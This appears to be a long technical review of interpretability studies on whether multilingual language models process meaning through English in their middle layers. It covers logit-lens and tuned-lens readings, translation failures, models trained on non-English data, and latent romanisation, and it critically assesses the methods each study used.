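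In a related test of complete expressions, the hidden states for "5+3" were most similar to those for "five plus three", but they were also more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. This suggests that the states represent the value as well as the wording.

The code experiments used Llama-2. At 6,923 commas in Python lists, the lens gave the English word "and" a higher probability in the middle layers than the token that came next. After "[1.0, 2.0,", for example, that token could be "3". Only the final layers favoured the Python token. Wu and colleagues used the words "or" and "not" as baselines, and both were less probable than "and" throughout.

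These baselines show that the lens doesn't favour every short English word equally, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that the comma alone raises the probability of "and", which often follows a comma in English prose. Comparing the probability of "and" at commas inside lists with its probability at other commas in the programs would test this.

Wu and colleagues also examined 540 arguments in function calls. The Python function "range", for example, takes a start and an end, which a programmer might write as "0" and "n". In the early and middle layers, the hidden state was closer to the argument's name, such as "end", than to the expression that came next, such as "n". They interpret this to mean that the model first represents the argument's role in English. But "end" is also a common word in programs, and when a program defines its own function, the argument's name already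 appears in the text. The reading shows that the model has information about the argument's role, but it is weaker evidence that this information is in English.

The results for code make it hard to interpret the lens readings as evidence of translation, because a comma-separated list has no original wording that a model could translate into English and back. The middle layers seem to represent what should come next, and in these models the lens shows that representation as an English word.

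### Correct readings before wrong answers

Researchers can also test what the middle layers do by studying a model's mistakes. If the lens shows the right word in English but the model then answers wrongly in Marathi, the mistake probably occurs in the later layers. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in word translation.

They chose 400 English words, divided equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to collect equivalents and synonyms in 36 languages. They then had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into each of these languages, giving 108 combinations, and read the last ten layers of each model with the lens.

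They separate two stages. In the first, which they call task-solving, the model identifies what the source word means. In the second, it finds the word in the target language. A failure counts as a translation failure if some earlier layer gave a correct equivalent, in any language except the source language, and the final layer got the answer wrong. With $c_j(x)$ equal to 1 if layer $j$ gives a correct equivalent of the word $x$ in any permitted language and 0 otherwise, and $f(x)$ equal to 1 if the final answer is correct in the target language, the loss for one word is

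$$\max_{j < L} c_j(x) - f(x)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Adding up the losses and dividing by the number of wrong final answers gives the proportion of failures that occurred after a correct reading.

For most combinations of languages, the models failed more often after a correct reading in an earlier layer than without one. Such translation failures made up 71.6 per cent of Aya's failures for Spanish words and 59.6 per cent for Hindi. In Llama, the shares were 68.0 per cent for Spanish and 58.2 per cent for Hindi. The highest share was 91.1 per cent, for Llama's translations from Spanish into Marathi. Aya had a correct reading in some earlier layer 84.6 per cent of the time for Spanish words and 76.1 per cent for Hindi.

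In Telugu, by contrast, Aya had a correct reading for only 25.3 per cent of words, and translation failures made up just 17.5 per cent of its errors. For most Telugu words, the model apparently never reached a correct meaning to translate.

But English accounted for only 48.5 per cent of the correct readings in Llama and 30.7 per cent in Aya. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages. These figures combine successful and failed translations. If the mix of languages is the same in the failed ones, English accounted for fewer than half of their correct readings in Llama and fewer than a third in Aya.

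Even these shares may be too high for English. The instructions were in English whatever the source language, and the method works less well for words of several tokens. After each step, Bafna and colleagues added the final layer's token to the text, so the middle layers had to produce, for example, the second piece of a Hindi word after a first piece from another language. English words are more often single tokens, which probably makes them easier to find.

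Trinley, Nakai and colleagues also found, in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, that Aya-23-8B doesn't rely on a single pivot language. During translation, the model activated representations of languages with similar structures. The idea that a model always passes through English therefore describes Aya poorly, although it could still be true of Llama.

Bafna and colleagues describe the late failures as translation failures, and the pattern looks like one. Of the translations that Llama and Aya got right, 91.6 and 92.6 per cent respectively had also appeared correctly in another language in an earlier layer. The target language usually became dominant in about the last four layers. For target languages such as Marathi, the correct words in other languages disappeared in those layers, and no correct word in the target language replaced them.

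Yet the concept space that Wendler and colleagues propose would produce the same pattern if the model represented a concept but could not find the Marathi word for it. A mixture of correct readings in English, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages fits this explanation at least as well as it fits translation from English.

The kind of mistake a model makes could help decide between the two. Spanish "primavera" means only the season, but English "spring" can also mean a metal coil. If a model translated "primavera" into the Marathi word for a coil, the English word would be a likely cause. Bafna and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether such mistakes occur.

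The two stages also aren't fully separate. Aya had correct readings 32.9 percentage points more often when it translated from Spanish into English than into Amharic. If the first stage were independent of the target language, the rates should be the same. Part of the gap may come from the lens, since English words are easier to read with it and count as correct wherever they appear. But the target language could also affect how well the model works out the meaning.

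Model size seems to help mainly with the last stage. On four language combinations, Llama-3.1 70B had about as many correct readings in earlier layers as the 8B model but gave more correct final answers. Many of its failures were still translation failures.

### Facts and mathematical problems

To recall the capital of Canada, a model has to identify the country, retrieve Ottawa and write the name in the right language. Schut and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the layers where this happens. They added random noise to the name of the country so that the model could no longer give the answer. Then they restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

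In all four of their models, the important states were in similar layers whether the question was in English, German, Dutch or French. The main ones were at the country's name in the middle layers and again later, where the model probably retrieves the city. This doesn't show that the models use the same language for every question, because German and English facts could have different representations in the same layers. Schut and colleagues also cite Fierro and colleagues, who found that models gather information about the subject independently of language but extract the answer in a language-dependent way. This would place some factual errors at the same late stage as the translation failures.

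A model solving a mathematical problem doesn't have to find the right word for its answer in each language, because "18" is the same in every language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* uses such problems to study latent reasoning, meaning progress towards an answer that the model hasn't yet written out. The researchers tested three models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 school problems in 11 languages. They cut off each model's written reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately.

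In English, French and Chinese, the 32B model got about a fifth of the problems right on the first attempt without any written reasoning. To compare languages, the researchers combined two quantities. With $a(r)$ for the accuracy when the model sees a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ for the share of correct cases in which the answer already appears in that part, their score is

$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

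A high score means the model often gives the right answer before it writes it down. On the school problems, the 32B model scored 0.53 in English and 0.51 in French but only 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. On harder competition problems, its English score fell to 0.06, and it scored no higher in any other language.

Some of these early answers may come from memory. The researchers changed one number in English problems that the 32B model had solved without written reasoning. In 32 per cent of cases, at least one of the model's ten attempts still gave the old answer. This is an upper limit on recall from memory, because the old answer was still correct in about a tenth of the edited problems. But the model solved 81 per cent of the paraphrased English problems without written reasoning, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised the wording.

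The researchers used the lens to record, at each layer, how highly the first token of the correct number ranked among all tokens. The curves had similar shapes in all 11 languages. But numerals are the same in English and Swahili, so these readings can't show whether the model goes through an intermediate step in English. Tracking English number words such as "eighteen" could have shown such a step, but the researchers tracked only numerals.

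The study is also weak evidence that the model fails at the last step, when it has to find the word for its answer. The model does much worse in Swahili than in English even though the answer needs no translation, so finding the word can't be the whole problem. The model may understand the Swahili question less well, as Aya did with Telugu words, or reason less well with Swahili text.

The researchers based their claim of an English-centred pathway on how similar the hidden states for each language were to those for the same problem in English. German, Chinese and Russian states were more similar to the English ones than Japanese or Telugu states were. For German, the similarity was almost as high when the model got the problem wrong, so a shared correct answer can't be the reason for it.

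Similarity is symmetric, so the closeness of German states to English ones doesn't show that English is at the centre. The researchers did compare each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, but that average includes Swahili and Telugu, which the model handles poorly and which probably lower it. A fairer test of whether English has a special position would use German or Chinese as the reference.

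## Models trained on other mixtures of languages

About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English. If that explains the English in its middle layers, a model trained mostly on Chinese should show Chinese there. A model trained on many languages in similar amounts might show several of them, or none. If English appeared in all of these models, the cause would have to be something other than English's share of the training text.

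If the readings follow the training data, then English would dominate because developers had more text in it than in any other language, not because a language model needs it to work across languages. We still couldn't tell whether the English-centred or the language-agnostic view is right, because both allow for a dominant language other than English.

### Models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic

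Zhong and colleagues compared Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training, mostly on Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The researchers tested 166 words with translation, repetition and cloze prompts, and chose words that are written differently in Chinese and Japanese, such as 原则 and 原則 ("principle"). The table shows which languages stood out in the middle layers for each answer language.

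| Model | Training text | Japanese answer | French answer | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese | English, some Japanese | English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese | mostly English | mostly Japanese |

So a model's internal language need not be English, and a model can have more than one. The lens shows mostly English before LLM-jp's French answers and mostly Japanese before its Chinese ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target language.

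Spelling may account for part of this. 原則 is also the traditional Chinese spelling of the word, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. When LLM-jp is about to write Chinese, a reading of 原則 could therefore be another spelling of the Chinese answer rather than a sign that the model is working through Japanese.

Swallow was an exception when it translated between French and Chinese, because Japanese was more probable when the target was French than when it was Chinese. Similarity to the target would predict the reverse. Zhong and colleagues suspected that stray French–Chinese word pairs in the training data were the cause but couldn't check. In a follow-up, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same team varied the source and target languages separately. They found that a source close to Japanese raises the probability of Japanese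 in the earlier middle layers, and a target close to Japanese raises it in the later ones. This points to a simpler explanation for the exception, since Swallow translates into French from Chinese, which is closer to Japanese than French is.

In LLM-jp-3, a later version of LLM-jp, the leading language could change twice before the answer. The team calls this a "Probabilistic Cascade", in which a language close to the source leads first, followed by one close to the target and then the target itself. From French to Chinese, the order would be English, Japanese, Chinese. It seems more likely that the hidden state moves gradually across the space, passing near the tokens of related languages, than that the model translates one word three times.

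The final change from English to Japanese may be much the same for every word. For 30 words in Swallow, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the hidden state after layer 26, where the lens usually showed English, from the state after layer 40, and averaged the differences. When they added this average to a layer-26 state, the top readings became Japanese. The average was large in only a few of its 5,120 entries, which the researchers think encode language. But the difference includes everything the last 14 layers do, including any processing they do before every output, whatever its language. Repeating the subtraction with English answers would show how much of the difference is specific to Japanese.

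### What counts as the training mixture

The follow-up covered eight specialised models, two each for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. In each pair, one was an English-centred model further trained in the other language, and the other was trained on both languages from scratch. On cloze tasks in their own languages, the further-trained models showed that language in the middle layers, but English was stronger in most of them. The models trained from scratch relied mainly on their own language and showed little English. The French model Lucie was an outlier, probably because some of the English test words are also French words.

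These results only loosely match the mix of languages in training. Swallow's later training was 90 per cent Japanese, and English still led. Over both stages, though, Swallow was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens of English and 92 billion of Japanese, a ratio of nearly 20 to 1. Given that ratio, Japanese shows up surprisingly clearly, and coming last may have helped. Jais, the Arabic model trained from scratch, had twice as much English as Arabic in its training data (59.0 against 29.4 per cent), yet it is one of the models that relied mainly on their own language. The Arabic results are less certain than the others because GPT-4 translated the words and the team had limited means of checking the translations.

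Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the internal language affects the content of an answer. They wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as its official language or longest river. They first named the country to get reference answers for, say, Japan and the United States. Then they replaced the name with "our country" and tracked both answers through the layers. When they asked Llama-2 in Japanese for the official language of "our country", the lens first showed English as the answer and then Japanese, but the model finally answered, in Japanese, that it was English. In Swallow and LLM-jp-3, the word for Japanese appeared much earlier. When the question was in English, all three models favoured the American answers.

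The English reading here is a different fact, not just a different word for the same thing, so this result is more interesting than the word lists. It still doesn't show that the internal language caused the wrong answer. A model trained on a lot of Japanese has also learned that "our country" in a Japanese text usually means Japan, and that knowledge could produce the right answer whatever language the middle layers are closest to.

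### A shared space without a readable language

Wu and colleagues tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for two separate properties. The models were Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 (which they describe as Chinese-dominant) and BLOOM (whose training text had no dominant language).

The first property is a shared space. If $h(x)$ is the hidden state at the end of an English sentence $x$, $x'$ is its Chinese translation and $u$ is an unrelated Chinese sentence, a shared space should give

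$$\cos(h(x), h(x')) > \cos(h(x), h(u))$$

Across 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers.

The second property is a readable internal language. Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences through the models and estimated the language of the lens readings at each layer. Baichuan-2 reversed the Llama pattern. When it processed English text, its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese and became closer to English only at the end. BLOOM's intermediate layers had no clear dominant language, and most of the tokens closest to them were symbols with no clear meaning.

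A small invented example shows how BLOOM can represent languages in a shared space without that space favoring English. Suppose hidden states have three coordinates. The first represents meaning, and every token vector is zero there. The vector for "flower" is (0, 1, 0) and the vector for 花 is (0, 0, 1). In one model, an English sentence and its translation both end in the state (10, 1, 1). "Flower" and 花 get equal scores, so the lens doesn't favor either language. In another model, both sentences end in (10, 3, 1). They still share a state, but the lens now makes "flower" about seven times as probable as 花.

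Conversely, a French and a German prompt could both give the reading "flower" while their hidden states differ in everything the lens doesn't pick up. So English readings for many languages don't prove that the space is shared, and the lack of a readable language isn't evidence against it.

BLOOM is the best evidence so far that a model can represent translations similarly without passing through a dominant language. This fits the language-agnostic view, at least for BLOOM, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Unrelated sentences usually differ in topic, so the similarity between translations could reflect a shared topic more than a shared meaning. A harder comparison would use sentences that make a different claim about the same topic. The lens may also work badly on BLOOM, since the tuned-lens paper found it unreliable for some models. In that case, a better tool could still find a readable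 language.

Baichuan-2's Chinese readings fit the idea that the middle layers reflect the mix of languages in the training text. Nobody outside the company can check how well they fit, because, as Zhong and colleagues note, the exact proportions of English and Chinese in that text are not public.

### Aya, Qwen and a model that reasons in Japanese

Aya-23 was also trained on a balanced mixture of languages. Trinley and colleagues compared its 8B version with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model with further training on Chinese. Using word-translation prompts, they tracked the lens probabilities of the correct word in 13 languages. In translation between English and Chinese, Llama-3.1 showed English until the final layers, while Chinese-LLaMA showed Chinese through most of the network. In Aya, the probabilities of several languages rose between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese,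 which was neither the source nor the target, but English was still the most probable.

Translation from English to Chinese is a poor test of whether English is a pivot, because English is also the source language. The comparison over all 54 translation tasks is more useful. The team measured the area under each language's probability curve, and this area differed significantly between Aya and Llama for eight of the 13 languages. The target language affected the area for 12 languages, and the source language for only seven. Some of that difference comes from the measure itself, because the area includes the final layers, where the target language has to appear.

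Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fits the account based on training data less well. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) selected it as a model trained mainly on Chinese, alongside the Japanese LLM-jp-3 and Google's Gemma 3, which served as the English model. The researchers asked factual questions about different countries in English, Japanese and Chinese. Before each question, they inserted long passages about one culture to disturb the internal language. For Qwen2.5, the method identified English as the internal language in 33 of 35 combinations of question, passage language and passage length. Even when the question and passages were both in Chinese, it identified English in three of five cases. For Gemma 3, it identified Chinese in all five of those cases.

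I would be a mistake to read this as proof that Qwen2.5 thinks in English.

The model got at most 1 per cent of the Japanese and Chinese questions right, so most of these readings come from prompts that it couldn't answer. The method also picks the language whose readings are most stable from layer to layer, which isn't necessarily the most probable language. It sorts single tokens into only three languages, so a meaningless fragment in Latin letters will probably count as English.

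*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* makes a closer comparison, because each of its three models after the first was made by training the previous one further. The first is Qwen-3-8B, the second is a Swallow version trained further on Japanese text, and the third, CAT-Thinking, was then trained with rewards for reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese text made a large difference to the written reasoning. When Qwen-3-8B was trained with the same kind of reward but without that text, only 6 of its 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. The Swallow-based model reached 100 per cent within a few hundred steps.

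The lens readings come from the first token of the written reasoning. On science questions in English, Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than the other two models. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted towards English and CAT-Thinking towards other languages. The tokens in CAT-Thinking looked mostly Japanese from the early layers on, which the paper presents as a sign that the Japanese reasoning is more than a surface effect. However, the curves suggest that the rewards mainly changed the layers that determine the output language.

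The first token is also a poor place to look, because on these science questions CAT-Thinking begins its reasoning with a stock Japanese sentence 99.6 per cent of the time, asking whether it may solve the problem. A Japanese reading there may reflect that sentence, and is little evidence of how the model later works out the answer.

### Small models that differ only in their data

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by training their own models. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90 per cent to 20 per cent and divided the rest equally among the other four languages. The models used tokenizers built from equal amounts of all five languages. They also trained one model on only the four languages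 other than English.

The team looked at *features*, directions in a model's activations that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. If $p_\ell(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s activity that falls in language $\ell$, its multilingual score is

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f) \log p_\ell(f)$$

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In every 12-layer model the average score was highest in the middle layers. The model trained without English also peaked there, in layers 5 and 6. The four-layer models didn't show this pattern.

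English is therefore not necessary for languages to share middle layers. However, the score can exaggerate how much meaning the languages share. A feature counts as active in a 16-token passage if it responds to any one token, so a feature for commas or digits would look highly multilingual.

As the share of English in the training data increased, the other languages' overlap with English features rose from 77 to 84 per cent. But the other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89 per cent, which would be surprising if English were the centre of the model's representation space.

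In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) created two languages with identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. They gave every token in an English vocabulary a twin with a different number, and randomly encoded each training text in either the original tokens or the twins. A model has to learn from the training texts that the two languages match.

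A model trained on equal shares of two languages gave matching tokens almost unrelated vectors, with an average cosine of 0.02. It predicted each language slightly worse than a model trained on that half of the text alone. With a 90/10 split, the cosine rose to 0.28, and hidden states for matching texts were also more similar. The model predicted the rare language about as well as a model trained on twice as much text in that language alone. Training updates for the two languages were also more alike, with an average cosine of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the equal split.

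This suggests why a dominant language might become the centre of a model. Once the model has learned to process the common language, the easiest way to learn a rare one may be to connect it to what it has already learned. With two equally common languages, the model can build two separate systems. But with ten equally common clones, each language again benefited from the others, perhaps because the model lacked the capacity for ten separate systems. That would help explain how BLOOM could have a shared space without a dominant language.

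The effect was much weaker for real languages. In English–French models, the rarer language still gained from the common one, but the gain shrank with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that unequal shares of the two languages made their hidden states more similar. The models were small, with 85 million parameters outside the token vectors in most runs. The researchers suggest that such models may rely too much on surface patterns to benefit from shared meaning.

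Influence can also run from the second language to English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They wanted to know whether the second language changes where a model places English concepts, for example whether "wedding dress" moves along a line from red to white.

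Two separately trained models have different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's space to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared 1,000 other concepts along 50 such contrasts. If $x_w$ is the vector for concept $w$ and $u_i$ the direction of contrast $i$, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ over a set of concepts $C$ is

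$$D_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C} \left|\, x_w^a \cdot u_i^a - x_w^b \cdot u_i^b \,\right|$$

In all 32 comparisons, the measured disagreement was greater than the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point. The excess was largest, on average, in the middle layers. Llama-2 gives English readings in the same layers where, in these small models, a second language alters English the most. An "English" space in a multilingual model may therefore differ from the space that training on English alone would produce.

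The size of the effect depends on the measure. On average, $D_i$ exceeded ordinary variation by 0.386 in the hidden states, but the overlap between each concept's 25 nearest neighbours changed by only 0.015 more than usual, so the concepts shifted along the chosen lines but mostly kept their neighbours. The bilingual models had either the same amount of English and twice as much training, or the same amount of training and half as much English, so neither comparison held both constant. A model trained on English and a clone of English could help separate the effect of a real second language from the effect of learning a second vocabulary. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only one model for each bilingual condition and didn't test whether the shifts affect what the models write.

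### Tokenizers, size and training order

Comparisons between existing models can't isolate the effect of the language mixture, because too much else varies. Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp have vocabularies of 32,000, 43,176 and 96,867 tokens. Llama-2 has no token for many Japanese characters and encodes each of them as bytes, usually three. A two-character word can then take six tokens, and Zhong and colleagues multiply the six probabilities. If each token had a lens probability of 0.5, the word would get less than 0.02, while a word with its own token would get 0.5. This could explain why some of the Japanese is missing from Llama-2's middle layers.

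Even with the same number of parameters, the models differ in how much text they were trained on. Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and LLM-jp on 300 billion. How well a model handles a language depends on the amount of training text in that language as well as its share of the total. In the Aya comparison, the models also differ in how much instruction training they had after pretraining.

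The effect of training order is hardest to separate from that of the language mixture in models like Swallow. Swallow was trained on English first and Japanese second, while LLM-jp was trained on both together. Any difference between them could come from the share of each language, the training order or the vocabulary size. Training two copies of a model on the same texts in different orders would isolate the effect of order. The kind of text may matter too, as OpenSeal's comparison of translated sentence pairs with ordinary text suggested.

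Harrasse and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues control for most of these factors, but their models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and they mainly measure shared features and the positions of concepts. The claim that a model's internal language follows its training data rests mainly on lens readings from much larger models that differ in several ways at once. A direct test would be to train models of Llama-2's size with the same tokenizer and training schedule, varying only the share of each language in the training data, and apply the lens to each model.

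## Why a state with no language could still read as English

Suppose a hidden state had only two entries. The first measures how strongly the state expresses the concept of a flower. The second measures language, with positive values for English and negative ones for Chinese. If the logit lens can choose only between "flower" and 花, it can arrive at the same preference for English in two quite different ways:

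| Case | "flower" | 花 | Hidden state | Scores | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | (0.7, −0.5) | (5, 0) | 5 and 3.5 | 82% |
| B | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (5, 1.5) | 5.75 and 4.25 | 82% |

The scores differ by 1.5 in both cases, so the probabilities are the same. In case B, the vectors for the two tokens contain the concept equally, and "flower" scores higher because the hidden state has an English component. In case A, the hidden state has no language component, and "flower" scores higher because its vector contains more of the concept than the vector for 花 does. The globe that Wendler and colleagues sketched is a version of case A.

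For any state $h = (c, \ell)$, the lead of "flower" over 花 is

$$(w_{\text{flower}} - w_{花}) \cdot h = \begin{cases} 0.3c + \ell & \text{in case A} \\ \ell & \text{in case B} \end{cases}$$

In case A, therefore, even a state that leans towards Chinese can read as English. At (5, −1) the lead is 0.5, and the lens still gives "flower" a probability of 62 per cent. The example leaves out normalisation, which changes the size of the lead but not which token leads.

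Adding −3 to the language entry in case A changes the state to (5, −3) and leaves the concept entry at 5. The scores become 3.5 and 5, and the lens gives 花 82 per cent. A model's last layers could change "flower" to 花 in this way, by giving a language to a state that had none, without translating from English. But adding −3 also reverses the reading in case B, so the change doesn't show which case we are looking at. Zhong and colleagues' experiment with Swallow, in which one average vector turned English readings into Japanese ones, fits both cases for the same reason.

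A lens reading depends on the token vectors as much as on the hidden state. To separate their effects, researchers could measure the language axis without the token vectors, for instance by taking the average difference between hidden states for English and Chinese texts, and see where the state for "fleur" lies on it. They would still have to choose a zero point on that axis. They could also insert the state into another prompt and have the model generate text from it, a check called a patchscope.

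### What the token vectors contribute

English tokens could have an advantage under the lens that raises their scores whatever the prompt is about, or one that depends on the concept. The advantage in case A is the second kind, since "flower" gains from its vector only when the state is related to flowers.

Differences in the lengths of token vectors could contribute to either kind. In the largest Llama-2, these lengths have a standard deviation of 0.23, according to Wendler and colleagues. Suppose a normalised state with a length of about 90 has a cosine of 0.1 with both "flower" and 花, but the vector for "flower" is one standard deviation longer. The score for "flower" is then about 2.1 higher, which makes it about eight times as probable as 花. The published figures cover the whole vocabulary, so we can't tell from them whether English vectors are longer than Chinese ones.

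Token frequency is a more likely source of a blanket advantage for English. If a hidden state has a component in the direction that Cancedda linked to token frequency, common tokens will score higher, and many of those are English in a model trained mostly on English. This could explain why the lens picks "flower" over 花 once the state represents the right concept, but it can't explain why the lens picks "flower" over "table".

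In the early layers, the lens spreads its probability widely and no language stands out, which is some evidence against a strong advantage for English in every state. But entropy measures only how widely the probability is spread, so most of the tokens sharing it could still be English. The early states may also contain little of the component that favours common tokens.

None of the baselines in the lens studies settles the matter. Wu and colleagues used a chance baseline and a few control words, and Wendler and colleagues ran no control for token frequency. One could add such a control by measuring the lead of "flower" over 花 on prompts about other words and subtracting the average:

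$$\text{corrected lead} = (w_{\text{flower}} - w_{花}) \cdot \left(h_{\text{fleur}} - \overline{h}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

If "flower" leads by just as much when the prompt is about mountains, the corrected lead is zero and the advantage didn't depend on content. But this correction can rule out only a bias that ignores content, so it wouldn't expose case A. In the two-entry example, a prompt about mountains gives a state of (0, 0), where neither token leads, so the corrected lead is still 1.5.

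Comparisons between models have a similar limit. The lens gave Chinese readings for English text in Baichuan-2, so it doesn't favour English in every model. But training shapes a model's token vectors together with its hidden states, so Baichuan-2 could be the reverse of case A, with Chinese vectors that contain more of each concept than the English ones.

### English words or Latin letters

English uses the Latin alphabet, so a preference for Latin letters could look like a preference for English. There is good evidence that some models prefer Latin letters. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B translate French "porte" ("door") into Hindi. In the lens readings, they found pieces of the Hindi word in Latin letters ("darwaza"), such as "aza". The pieces appeared and disappeared between layers 20 and 29, before the model produced the word in Devanagari, the usual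 script for Hindi. The researchers call this latent romanisation.

To measure how often romanised tokens appear in a model's layers, researchers had Gemma-2-9B translate over 100 English words into each of seven languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. They romanised the correct answers and searched the last ten layers for matching tokens with a lens probability above 10 per cent. Romanised tokens appeared for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese.

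In most languages, romanised tokens appeared at no more than 1 per cent of words' first tokens in any layer, but at up to 20 per cent of their last tokens. Saji and colleagues suggest that the first token involves a harder decision. By the last token, the model only has to finish spelling a word it has already selected, which may be why the readings then look like spelling. Token position could also explain the Chinese exception, because a word that is a single token has no later tokens where romanised pieces could appear. Saji and colleagues attribute the exception to the writing system and to the large amount of Chinese text in training.

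Wendler and colleagues took all their readings just before the first token, where romanised forms are rare. Saji and colleagues also found the English word at that point, from the middle layers on, when Gemma translated from French into Malayalam or Tamil. So "flower" isn't a romanised form of the answer. A preference for Latin letters also can't explain why Llama-2 showed English before German and French answers, since those languages use the same alphabet.

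Some overlap may remain in the Russian results, because Wendler and colleagues' filter for shared first tokens can't detect similar words in different alphabets. Russian "тигр" ("tiger") would pass the filter, although its romanised form, "tigr", begins with the same three letters as the English word. A romanised "t" or "ti" would count towards English. The counting rule can also err in favour of Chinese, because it counts the first byte of the Chinese character as well as the whole character, and 花, for example, shares its first byte with 4,095 other characters.

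Script matters more for methods that don't look for a particular word, because the share they count as English could include pieces of other languages written in Latin letters, such as "aza".

Tokenization also makes Latin letters easier to recognise. Llama-3's tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into bytes, and someone reading a chart can't interpret part of a character. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) uses the older Llama-2-13B for its main illustration because that model's vocabulary has single tokens for these characters. In models without such tokens, a Hindi word could be forming in the middle layers as a string of bytes while the only readable tokens nearby are Latin.

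Transliteration separates the alphabet from the language better than translation can. The researchers gave Llama-2-13B the Malayalam word for "tiger", "kaduva", and asked for the same word in Devanagari letters. Between layers 20 and 40, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which are pieces of the Malayalam word in Latin letters. The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite 130 Malayalam words in Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek letters, and romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts. These pieces were more frequent than in Saji and colleagues' translation, repetition and cloze tasks. This makes sense because transliteration depends on a word's sound and doesn't require its meaning.

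Gurgurov and colleagues also found that the hidden states represent script as a separate direction. They took 900 Hindi and Arabic sentences in both the native script and Latin letters and averaged the difference between the two versions' hidden states at each layer. Adding the resulting vector while the model was answering a question in Devanagari made it answer in Hindi with Latin letters, with much the same content. An average of the Hindi and Arabic vectors also moved Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters. Applying the vector in the opposite direction sometimes moved Polish into Cyrillic, Indonesian into Thai script and French into Arabic script. The vector apparently represents only whether the script is Latin, and something else determines which non-Latin script the model uses.

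They next looked for the attention heads that control the choice. If $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, the model's preference for the native script is

$$m = \log \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{native}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Latin}} e^{z_t}$$

where each sum covers the tokens that begin with a character of that script. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from a run on a native-script sentence into a run on its romanised version and measured the change in $m$. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads between layers 20 and 30 had large effects. Copying five of them throughout the answer turned Latin output into Devanagari every time, and copying them for the first token alone did so 36 per cent of the time. In the other direction, many heads had small effects and none stood out.

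The model seems to use Latin letters by default and switch to another script only in later layers. This could explain the romanised pieces, since a lens reading from before the switch would show Latin letters whatever the language. Saji and colleagues go further and describe romanisation as a bridge from concepts to words in other scripts. But the bridge is probably not necessary, because in their own results most words reach their native script with no romanised reading above the threshold. When the same model translated into romanised Malayalam or Tamil, the answer did appear one or two layers earlier than in the native script, as expected if the late switch takes a little extra computation.

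### The tuned lens

So far all the readings come from the logit lens. The tuned lens adds a correction for differences between layers. For each layer $j$, researchers train a matrix $A_j$ and a vector $b_j$ to transform the hidden state before the unembedding matrix reads it:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\left(W \, \text{norm}\left(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j\right)\right)$$

Training adjusts $A_j$ and $b_j$ until the reading is as close as possible to the model's final output. This helps show how early a prediction is available. But Wendler and colleagues were looking for a detour through English, and they argued that the training would "optimize away" any sign of it. The final output is 花, so a reading of "flower" at layer 50 counts as an error that the training is meant to remove.

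In the two-entry example, a matrix that changes nothing and a vector $b_j = (0, -3)$ would be enough to make the tuned lens give 花 for both the neutral state in case A and the English-leaning state in case B. Saji and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because they expected it to replace romanised readings with the native script in the same way.

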